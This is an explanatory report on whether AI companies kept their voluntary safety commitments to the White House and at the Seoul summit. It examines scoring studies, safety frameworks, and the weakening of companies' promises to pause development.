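# Do AI companies keep their voluntary safety commitments? The research and its lessons for AI summits

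## What did AI companies promise, and what would count as keeping a promise?

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have made public promises to governments about safety. These include testing models for dangerous abilities before release, publishing the results, and protecting the models from theft. The promises are called voluntary commitments because no law punishes a company that breaks one. Two sets have received most of the attention. Sixteen companies made eight promises to the White House in 2023 and 2024 (the White House commitments). In May 2024, sixteen companies, including nine from the first group, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul (the Seoul commitments).

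It is hard to find out whether the companies kept their promises because the promises were public but nobody had the job of checking them. KSL's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others agree to AI safeguards*, a story on the first signing in July 2023, reported that some of the promises called for outside oversight without settling who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the first comprehensive attempt to score the companies, describes the same gap as a key design flaw.

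### The White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House's voluntary commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed on 12 September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple was the last to sign, on 26 July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024).

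The original text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In plain words, each company undertook to:

1. Attack its own models to find their dangers before others do (red-teaming), using outside experts as well as staff, and looking at biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, self-copying and bias.
2. Work toward sharing information with other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards.
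3. Protect its unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies them has the model, so the company should limit access to staff who need it and run a program to detect insider threats.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses.
5. Build watermarks or similar tools so that people can recognize AI-generated audio and images.
6. Publish a report on each significant new model, covering its abilities, limits, suitable and unsuitable uses, safety tests and effects on society.
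7. Give priority to research on societal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Develop AI that helps with large problems such as climate change and cancer, and support education about AI.

Some of these promises are much easier to check than others. It is easy to check whether a company offers a bounty for reporting weaknesses, but there is no clear point at which it has failed to "prioritize" research. *Bravo to AI Companies That Agreed to Voluntary Commitments!*, a letter published in a newsletter the week after the first signing, argued that most of the points were so vague that the White House and the companies could declare success without much new effort. It considered watermarking the measurable exception. But even the watermarking promise covers only systems that a company introduces after it has developed its watermarking tool, and the White House set no date for developing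 one.

The July 2023 commitments that mention particular models apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text lists GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 among its examples of that frontier. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out within days that this left out every system no more capable than GPT-4. The meaning of "current" is also unclear, which matters more as time passes. If it means July 2023, the commitments cover nearly every flagship model released since. If it means the date of each release, they cover only models that are more powerful than all others at the time, and a company that always stays slightly behind the leader would never have to red-team its models under the commitments.

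The White House changed the scope of the promises for the companies that signed in September. Its *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) covers models more powerful than the signing company's own most advanced model. This makes sense for companies that trail the leaders, because each company's new best model counts wherever it ranks in the industry. A new model weaker than the company's best isn't covered, however many people use it. The September text is also less strict in places. Companies need to examine the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and they share information only as far as privacy law and their contracts allow. The text has no clause on whether the new scope also applies to the seven July signers, so anyone judging all sixteen companies by one standard has to decide whether it does.

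The companies set no end date for the promises but intended them to hold until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. In July 2023 the White House described them as "only a first step" toward binding rules. The next administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI but, as Wang and colleagues observe, did not undo the commitments. Their status since then has been somewhat unclear. In March 2025 the watchdog group The Midas Project reported that Anthropic had deleted them from its website. According to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025), co-founder Jack Clark then said the company still intended to honor them.

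### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul promises came out of the second in a series of international AI summits, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. The next will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to digitalswitzerland's *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027*. The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

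The British and South Korean governments announced the sixteen Seoul signatories on 21 May 2024, in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Nine had already signed the White House commitments or were established American companies. The other seven were Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Zhipu.ai from China, and Elon Musk's xAI. Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025, days before the Paris summit, as MLex (2025) reported.

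*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has three "outcomes". The full text is in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents.

The first is that companies identify, assess and manage the risks of their frontier AI, which the signatories define as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Each company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced it. The company explains how it chose the thresholds, describes the safeguards that will keep risks below them, and says what it will do if a model reaches one. If no safeguard can keep a risk below the threshold, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

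The second outcome is accountability, which here means that the company assigns internal roles, responsibilities and enough resources to carry out the first. The third is transparency. Companies promise to publish how they implement the commitments, except where that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit, and to share more detail with trusted bodies such as their home governments. They also promise to explain "how, if at all" outsiders help to judge whether they follow their own rules, so a company that involves no outsiders can satisfy this clause by saying so.

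To demonstrate all this, each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework, a policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does about them, before the Paris summit. That promise is easy to check because it names a document and a deadline. The promise to halt is harder to check because the company picks the threshold, measures its own model and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. Observers also have nothing to check until a model comes close to a threshold. A company that never halts may have kept its promise, or it may have set the threshold too high for any model to reach. The signatories did agree that "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but they did not specify who should assess this. They also kept the right to change their approach, provided they publish the change and their reasons.

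In a less noticed part of the Seoul text, the signatories affirmed a list of current best practices that repeats the eight White House commitments almost item for item. Samsung and Zhipu.ai therefore made roughly the same promises in 2024 that Google had made in 2023.

### Four meanings of "compliance"

Someone who asks whether a company complied may be asking any of four questions, and a good answer to one can be useless for another.

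They may want to know whether the company says it complied, which is the easiest evidence to get. In January 2025 Schrantz (2025) replied on Amazon's behalf to the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute at New York University, which had asked signatories for progress reports. Schrantz wrote that Amazon continued to invest in safety and security "in line with those commitments", but the letter's passage on security covers customers' data and doesn't mention model weights. Google went through the commitments by number in its own reply to the Center. Under model weights, it named its in-house security framework and an industry coalition, but neither of the two measures that the White House text spells out, an insider-threat program and limits on staff access. Both companies may well have such measures, but their letters don't establish that they do.

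A stricter test, which Wang and colleagues used in their scoring, is whether public documents show that the company did what it promised. Anthropic, for instance, publishes a report with each new model family that includes results of safety evaluations and red-teaming, so readers can see what it tested. The test's weakness is that the companies mostly did not promise to publish anything. Only the commitment on public reporting, and a sentence on red-teaming procedures that feeds into it, call for disclosure. A company could guard its model weights very well and have sound security reasons for keeping the details private.

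A still stricter test is third-party verification, in which an outsider with access confirms that the company kept its promise. Anthropic reports that two AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models) have tested its models. They are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic also reports that it holds an international certificate for AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, and Amazon told the Brennan Center that its cloud AI services hold the same certificate. These are only partial examples, because the outsiders examined a model's behavior or a management system. To confirm the promise on model weights, an auditor would have to see who can open the files and whether anyone would notice a theft.

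Finally, one can ask whether the promise changed what the company did. The clearest example is the bug bounty, a standing offer to pay people who report flaws. Under the White House text, a company may simply "include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs", so one whose bounty already covered AI in June 2023 kept that promise on the day it signed, without changing anything. Slaughter and May's *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* raised the same doubt about red-teaming, which the companies already carried out before release. The doubt also applies to the Seoul commitments, whose central demand Anthropic and OpenAI had met before they agreed to it. Anthropic had published its first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI's Anna Makanju, welcoming the commitments in the UK government announcement, referred to the framework that OpenAI had "adopted last year".

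Such a pledge can still be useful, because it might stop a company from dropping a costly practice once competitors drop theirs. But showing this would require knowing what the company would have done without the pledge, which nobody can observe directly. Partly to help answer this question, Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after signing on what they did for each commitment, though this would still be the company's own account.

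### The first checks

Journalists and civil society groups began checking on the commitments before academics did. In July 2024, a year after the first signing, MIT Technology Review sent a questionnaire to the seven original signatories, and six replied. A questionnaire is a good way to learn what companies think counts as keeping a promise, but it gives readers no way to check the answers.

*AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, an article in the newsletter Transformer marking the same anniversary, relied on interviews. Much of its evidence came from Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed companies' safety work for the project AI Lab Watch. OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with its models, and the bounties at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. Microsoft and Meta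 did not appear to test whether a model could copy itself, a danger the White House text names. Meta responded that it does test for autonomous hacking ability, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

These cases are less clearly breaches than the headline suggests. Transformer presents OpenAI's narrow bounty as a failure to meet the commitment, but Stein-Perlman also told the newsletter that a bounty with many such exclusions "arguably complies". The White House wording supports both views. Companies agreed either to reward people who report weaknesses "such as unsafe behaviors", which seems to include jailbreaks, or to add AI systems to a bounty they already had, which need not cover jailbreaks. As for self-copying, on one reading of the July 2023 scope, a company behind the frontier could skip that test without breaking its commitment. Stein-Perlman judged overall that most companies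 technically met most commitments, but often weakly. That seems about right for what the interviews can support, since there were few of them and Transformer did not ask every company a fixed set of questions. Outsiders could not do much better, because they lacked information about the companies' tests. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, told Transformer that even where companies said their red-teaming was comprehensive, nobody outside knew the results or exactly what the testers had looked for.

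The most methodical of these early reviews covered a related pledge. In February 2024, at a security conference in Munich, 27 AI companies and social media platforms signed an accord with eight commitments against deceptive AI content in elections. A year later, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) examined what the companies had reported on three occasions: in response to a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, in an update on the accord's website that September, and in response to the reviewers' own request in December. For each commitment, the reviewers rated whether a company's report showed that it had met the promise, partly met it, or made no progress or no report. They excused companies from promises that did not fit their business, such as content rules for the chip designer Arm, and kept each company's best rating from the three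 occasions.

Of the 27 companies, 85 percent gave the senator some information, fewer than half sent an update to the website, and 12 answered the Brennan Center. Across the three occasions, companies addressed on average about two thirds of the eight commitments. Six companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, responded all three times.

The Brennan Center accepted every company claim as stated, so its marks measure how fully a company described its work. Vague answers often earned a "partly met". The social media platform X, for example, wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but named no specific measure. The lowest mark is even harder to interpret, because a company that had done nothing would get the same mark as one that had done a great deal but never reported it.

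## What did the 2025 study of the White House commitments find, and how reliable are its scores?

Wang and colleagues found that, on average, the sixteen signatories' public documents supported just over half of what the companies had promised the White House. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Six large AI developers documented far more than the other ten companies, and this broad pattern is reliable. The exact percentages are less reliable, because some depend on debatable scoring choices and a few differ between versions of the paper. The scores measure what companies published, so a low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promises.

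### How eight promises became 480 scores

The four researchers, from Brown, Harvard and Stanford, based their approach on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an earlier scorecard of how openly AI companies describe their models. They split the eight commitments into 30 narrow yes-or-no questions, called indicators, drawn from the White House's wording. The commitment on public reporting became seven indicators, and the one on rewarding people who report weaknesses became two. The researchers scored 16 companies on every indicator, producing 480 scores.

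The researchers then gathered evidence, counting only documents that the companies themselves had released by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, technical reports and usage policies. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analyses. They searched by hand, then asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, a standard question about each company and indicator, and read the documents it linked to.

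Where an indicator concerned a particular model, the researchers looked at the company's flagship, such as o1 for OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for Anthropic and Phi-4 for Microsoft. This treats all sixteen companies alike, but it applies the commitments broadly. On a narrow reading of the July 2023 scope, most of them would not cover a small model like Phi-4.

Two authors independently scored all 480 pairs, giving a source and a quotation for each score. When they disagreed, the whole team discussed the case and settled on a final score. The team wrote the detailed criteria for a "yes" during the scoring, partly in response to these disagreements.

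For example, one indicator for model weight security was based on the White House text's call for "a robust insider threat detection program", meaning a way to notice when an employee tries to steal or leak valuable files. To earn the point, a company had to run such a program for its models or AI services. Anthropic earned it because its published security standard included an insider risk program. Meta had announced that it intended to detect insider threats but offered no evidence that it had started, so it got zero. IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce also got zero because, although they offer insider-threat tools to customers, Wang and colleagues found no clear statement that the companies used these tools to protect their own AI.

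The source listed beside OpenAI's zero is a 2024 article titled "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees". The title suggests that OpenAI was doing something about insider threats, but the study's rules did not accept a press article as evidence for the point. Palantir received the point automatically because, as far as the researchers knew, it did not develop frontier models.

### Who scored well, and on what

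Anthropic came next after OpenAI with 80%, followed by Google with 77%, Microsoft with 73%, and Amazon and Meta with 67% each. IBM scored 53%, and none of the remaining companies scored higher. Apple scored 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the others had had at least fifteen months.

The commitments differed almost as much as the companies did:

| Commitment | Indicators | Points awarded | Average |
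|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarking | 4 | 59 of 64 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 72 of 112 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 35 of 64 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 34 of 64 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 17 of 48 | 35% |
| Help with large problems, and education | 3 | 17 of 48 | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting weaknesses | 2 | 11 of 32 | 34% |
| Model weight security | 3 | 11 of 48 | 23% |

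Some points were very easy to earn. All sixteen companies described their models' capabilities, which they would want to do anyway to attract customers. All sixteen also got a point for joining a forum on safety standards, because they belonged to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group run by a government agency. Other points were harder to earn. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had documented red-teaming for every danger on the White House's list, and only those two had agreements to give a government institute access to their models. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

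Wang and colleagues found that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September.

These are nearly the same finding, because the July group consisted of the Forum's six members plus Inflection. Inflection scored only 37%, below the average for the September group, so there is little sign that signing early matters once Forum membership is taken into account. Membership also earns points directly, because the researchers accepted it as evidence for two of the four indicators on information sharing (sharing with other companies, and belonging to a forum that shares information on risks). But this explains only a little of the gap, which shrinks from 34 percentage points to about 30 without those two indicators.

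The rest is harder to explain. The authors suspect that the commitments already fitted the July signers' business better, which seems likely because the White House wrote them with those companies' products in mind. Large AI developers may also employ more people to write safety documents.

### Checking the arithmetic

Wang and colleagues give the overall average score as 52% in the abstract on the conference's web page, 53% in the abstract of the longer version, and 54% in the abstract of the published paper. Their score table shows 256 points out of 480, or 53.3%.

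The company scores also contain errors. In the text of the longer version, Anthropic and Microsoft tie with OpenAI at 83%, but Anthropic's indicator scores add up to 80% and Microsoft's to 73%. In the text of the published paper, Palantir and Scale AI get 11 points each, but the score table lists 14 for Palantir and 12 for Scale AI.

Most of these slips hardly matter, but the one involving Palantir affects the study's best-known result. Companies' average score for model weight security is 17% in the abstract and 23% in the table. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which is listed in the text among eleven companies with no points but has all three points in the table. So the total is either 8 of 48 points or 11 of 48. Leaving Palantir out would make more sense, since the researchers thought the promise did not apply to it. That gives 8 of 45, or 18%, and model weight security still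 comes last.

The watermarking scores have the same problem on a larger scale. Eight companies, including Anthropic, had no flagship model that produced audio or images, and the researchers gave each of them all four watermarking points by default. Dropping those 32 scores lowers the overall average to 224 of 448, or 50%. Anthropic's score falls from 24 of 30 to 20 of 26, or 77%, still slightly ahead of Google's.

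Removing the default points has a bigger effect lower in the ranking. Inflection, Adobe and Stability AI all had 11 points, but four of Inflection's were default points for models it didn't make. Without those four, Inflection falls from 37% to 27%, while the other two stay at 37%. Seven of the eight companies with default points were outside the Frontier Model Forum, so these points made the gap between members and non-members look smaller than it was. Without them, non-members average about 35% and members still average 74%.

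The score for bounties has a different flaw, which makes companies look worse. Wang and colleagues turned the White House's two options, a new bounty or AI added to an existing one, into separate indicators, so a company that did what it promised could get half marks. Google, for instance, extended its existing bounty to cover attacks on generative AI and scored 50%. Inflection started a pilot bounty but missed the point for extending one because it had no earlier bounty. If either option is enough, eight of the sixteen companies kept this promise, which raises the score from 34% to 50%.

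The overall average also depends on how the indicators are weighted. Each counts equally, so public reporting, which has seven indicators, has more than twice the influence of model weight security, which has three. Weighting the eight commitments equally instead would put the average at about 49%. Reassuringly, none of these alternatives moves the average very far from 50%.

### Would other scorers have agreed?

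The two scorers initially gave the same answer in 363 of 480 cases, or 75.6%. The authors call this "substantial agreement", but two people answering yes-or-no questions will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond what chance would produce by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance.

The paper doesn't report kappa or how often each scorer said yes. If each said yes about half the time, in line with the final scores, they would have agreed by chance in about half the cases. A rough estimate of kappa is then (0.756 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or about 0.51, which is usually considered moderate. A new pair of scorers might agree more often, because they would have the finished criteria from the start.

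The scorers disagreed in 117 cases, or about seven per company. Only three points separate OpenAI from Microsoft, so the order of the top four means little. The gap between Forum members and the other companies is much more reliable. It averages ten points per company, and differences of judgment could produce it only if they almost always favored the members.

Some of the scores were close calls, judging by the published reasons. Google got the point for limiting access to model weights based on a document about its production services in general, which restricts access to staff with a business need. Cohere had a similar rule for its cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools, but got zero because the rule was not specifically about weights. These explanations don't make it clear why the two companies were scored differently.

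The scores for external red-teaming raise a similar doubt. Cohere, Scale AI and Stability AI earned the point by taking part in a public event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. Salesforce reported two external red-teaming exercises but didn't earn the point because it hadn't described them in enough detail. Requiring detail is defensible, since readers can't judge an exercise that nobody describes. But joining a well-publicized event isn't obviously better evidence of the "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed" testing regime specified in the White House text.

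### What a zero means

The most serious objection to the study is that a score of zero can't distinguish a company that did nothing from one that acted but didn't publish enough evidence of it. A zero means only that the researchers found no sufficient public evidence. The Brennan Center's lowest mark has the same limitation. The researchers may also have missed documents, since they acknowledge that companies remove old pages and bury important ones deep in their websites.

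A company's silence is least informative about security, where the low score could partly reflect prudent secrecy. Wang and colleagues accept this, and also that most of the commitments never required companies to publish anything. They give two main arguments for scoring public evidence anyway. First, the companies made high-profile public promises and say they favor transparency, so it is fair to judge them on what they disclose. Second, at least one company met each indicator for model-weight security, so others could probably disclose more without any loss to themselves.

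This is a good argument for asking companies to publish more. Disclosing an insider-threat program hardly weakens it, and the study gave points for quite general statements. But the argument doesn't help much in interpreting the scores, since we can't infer from Anthropic's mention of its program whether Nvidia has one. The 17% or 23% for model weight security is best understood to mean that the public can't tell whether most companies protect their models, which is worrying in a different way from a finding that they don't.

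Other choices made the scoring more lenient. The researchers gave a company credit for an action that supported a commitment even when it was also doing something that undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partners with two child-safety organizations, although Wang and colleagues note that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They defend this way of scoring as a means of applying one baseline to every company, given how little the White House had specified. Still, a "yes" on a vague promise may mean only that the company did something relevant.

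The scorers were much stricter on public education. OpenAI and Microsoft had launched a $2 million fund for AI literacy, but OpenAI got no point for it because the fund's description covered AI's capabilities and left out its nature, limitations and impact. So the same score can reflect quite different amounts of effort on different indicators.

The study also does not test whether the promises changed what companies did, because it does not compare their conduct with what they did before signing or with that of companies that never signed. The standard search question asked for actions since the beginning of 2023, six months before the first signing, and some of the evidence is older. Wang and colleagues gave Salesforce its point for protecting children on the basis of a 2019 source, and two of Meta's points rest on material from 2022. Using such evidence is reasonable for checking whether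 a company's conduct matches its promise, but it means that even a perfect score would not show that the White House commitments had any effect.

### What the authors recommend

Wang and colleagues make three recommendations for future commitments, all of which respond to difficulties they had in scoring these ones.

The researchers want governments to word commitments precisely, with a specific goal and a statement of what evidence would show that a company had reached it. They had to invent that standard for all 30 indicators. They doubt that promises as broad as "protecting children" are meaningful at all. They suggest putting the details in an appendix to keep the main text readable.

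They also want commitments to fit each company's role. The White House asked companies that mostly don't develop models to guard model weights, which made little sense and caused the trouble over Palantir's score. It did better in its 2024 commitments against image-based sexual abuse, where Meta and Microsoft accepted different obligations because they run different kinds of platforms.

Finally, the researchers want the public to be able to verify what companies have done. They mainly suggest that each company report on its actions six months after signing and regularly after that. Companies would have to back their statements with evidence. Meta, for example, had claimed to meet the commitment on information sharing by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave points only for sharing information that was not already public.

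The closest thing to a model the researchers found was a web page where Anthropic tracks its own commitments. MLex's *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue* reported that the company listed 72 promises made over 16 months. The researchers praise the page for matching promises to actions and showing where promises made to different governments overlap, and they think all major AI companies could do the same. They add that the page doesn't establish whether Anthropic met their standard or the White House's.

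A page like this can save a company work. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), which follows a questionnaire for a separate set of international commitments, Anthropic answered a question about how it classifies risks by referring readers to the page. But the page is less exact than the six-month report that the authors propose. The July 2026 version describes Anthropic's work by theme and lists related sets of commitments under each one, so readers often can't tell which promise an action is meant to fulfill. The lists under risk assessment, cybersecurity and public reporting include the G7 code but not the White House commitments, even though the White House had asked for action on all three.

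## Have companies kept the commitments they made at the Seoul summit?

Twelve of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published a safety framework for severe risks by December 2025. Most of these frameworks are too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company follows them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all softened or dropped their own versions of the most demanding promise, which was to stop if a model's risks can't be controlled. It is less clear whether these changes break the Seoul commitments, because the signatories kept the right to change their approach.

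### Who published a framework

When the deadline for publishing a framework passed in February 2025, The Midas Project (2025) graded the sixteen original signatories and found that ten, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fulfilled every part of the promise. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU, 2025), breaks these results down further: six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short.

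Even the six successes were modest. The Midas Project gave its highest grade, a B-, to Anthropic and found vague risk thresholds at every company. So a company could get credit for a framework that covered every component, even if the graders thought it mediocre.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a list of the frameworks and counted twelve in March 2025, including a draft from xAI (METR, 2025). Nine months later, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covered the same twelve companies, so it seems that many companies published because of the deadline and no others followed. Ten of the twelve were original signatories, and the other two, Nvidia and Magic, joined later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists no framework for 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu. IBM only summarized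 its existing AI governance, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

More recent evidence covers only some of the signatories. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, found no framework from Mistral or Zhipu (now Z.ai). By that date, both companies' frameworks were almost sixteen months late.

Some of the companies that haven't published a framework have a partial excuse, because the commitments cover only frontier models and a company like Samsung may not build any. But every signatory agreed to publish a framework, and a company without frontier models could have written a short one explaining what it would do if it started building them. METR offers a sample framework for such companies. The excuse is weaker for Mistral and Z.ai, whose main business is developing large general-purpose models.

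### What the frameworks contain

Not every framework includes the Seoul promise to halt. In December 2025, METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six companies included both: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere included neither, and its framework deals mainly with harms such as malware, discrimination and insecure code.

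*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the same companies' frameworks in much more detail. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, how it analyzes them and sets thresholds, what safeguards it applies, and who makes and checks the decisions. The researchers published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores.

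Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The researchers calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve companies on each criterion.

| Dimension | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
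| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The overall ceiling is three times the median. This is good evidence that companies could promise more than they do now, because at least one competitor has already made each of the stronger promises. It doesn't prove that one company could make them all at once. The evidence is strongest for governance, where the gap is largest and companies can copy established practice from other industries. Even so, seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

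The criteria are considerably stricter than the Seoul text, so a median score of 18% does not mean that the typical company kept 18% of its Seoul promises. For example, the researchers wanted each company to state the maximum risk it would accept in terms of probability and severity, which the signatories never agreed to do. The researchers also scored only what companies wrote, so a company could score well with a strong framework that it ignored.

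### Why a breach is hard to establish

To show that a company broke its own framework, an outsider has to establish that a model reached a threshold, that the company had promised a particular response, and that it didn't carry out that response. Vague wording makes all three harder to establish. Stelling and colleagues found many thresholds that depend on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions, so a company and its critics could disagree about whether the same test results show that a model reached a threshold.

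The promised responses are often just as loose. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. A company can keep such a promise by considering a pause and deciding against it. In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Outsiders would find it very hard to prove that Meta had broken that promise, because they don't know what it could afford.

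The thresholds companies set under the Seoul commitments are supposed to be checkable, but even a company with inside information can struggle to check its own. Anthropic (2026), explaining why it had rewritten its framework, reported that its models had clearly approached some thresholds but that it often couldn't tell whether they had crossed them. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and by the time they finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

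Precise promises are much easier to check. Anthropic's log of policy updates (2026) includes an October 2024 review of its first year under its framework. The company had completed one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Anthropic judged that these small lapses posed minimal risk. It could identify the late evaluation as a lapse only because it had promised a specific interval, which it then extended to six months.

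### What the AI Safety Index adds

The Future of Life Institute tries to grade what companies do as well as what they write. For the July 2026 index, its staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each and Meta with a D+. (The text also gives OpenAI a C+, but a C is consistent with how the institute rounded the other scores.) Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek failed.

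These grades are only loosely related to the Seoul commitments. One of the 37 indicators concerns the commitments directly, while others cover topics such as user privacy and military work. The most closely related area is safety frameworks, where Anthropic got a B- and xAI a D. But Z.ai got a D- in that area despite having no framework, partly because it has a dedicated safety team. The institute took its indicators for this area from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, so agreement between the two assessments isn't independent confirmation.

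The evidence about conduct is more limited than the number of indicators suggests. Entries on how companies implement their policies rest partly on a survey that only Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful.

Some disclosures are more believable because they are unflattering. For example, OpenAI indicated that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The Seoul signatories promised to assess risks before deployment, but they didn't specify whether use by a company's own staff counts as deployment.

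Mistral argued in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the index penalizes open models like its own, whose weights anyone can download. It said that its customers can add the safety controls they need and outsiders can examine the models, whereas closed developers decide in private what is safe for everyone. This may be a fair complaint about some indicators, such as the one on preventing users from removing safeguards by further training. But it doesn't explain why Mistral has no framework, since Meta published one while releasing its Llama models openly. If anything, a developer of open models has more reason to set thresholds in advance, because it can't recall the weights after release.

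Axios also pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. These views probably affect some of the grades. For instance, one indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. The institute's opinions matter less for its finding on pause promises, because anyone can compare the old and new documents.

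### How the promises to pause became weaker

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. The reviewers objected that OpenAI's updated framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. They judged that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also retreated. As recently as December 2025, METR quoted Meta's promise that "we will stop development" if it could not mitigate a critical risk.

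Google had already suggested a similar condition in February 2025, just as the Seoul deadline arrived. It warned in its framework that its adoption of the safeguards "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols", because some safeguards do society much less good if only one developer uses them. More recently, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have all said they would support a pause, but only if companies in several countries stopped together under terms that everyone could verify.

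Anthropic's case is the best documented. The original 2023 version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic later summarized its 2024 version as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 let the company use temporary measures that reduced the risk to an acceptable level if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place immediately, but the promise did not depend on what competitors did.

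The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the demanding safety standards are now in the second group, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both of which involve "highly capable" models, which at the time meant models that could double the pace of AI progress.

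| Situation, if Anthropic's safeguards are inadequate | Seoul commitments | Anthropic's earlier policy | Anthropic's policy since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Don't develop or deploy | Don't train or deploy | Delay for as long as the lead lasts |
| All rivals with such models have strong safeguards | Don't develop or deploy | Don't train or deploy | Delay until its safeguards match theirs |
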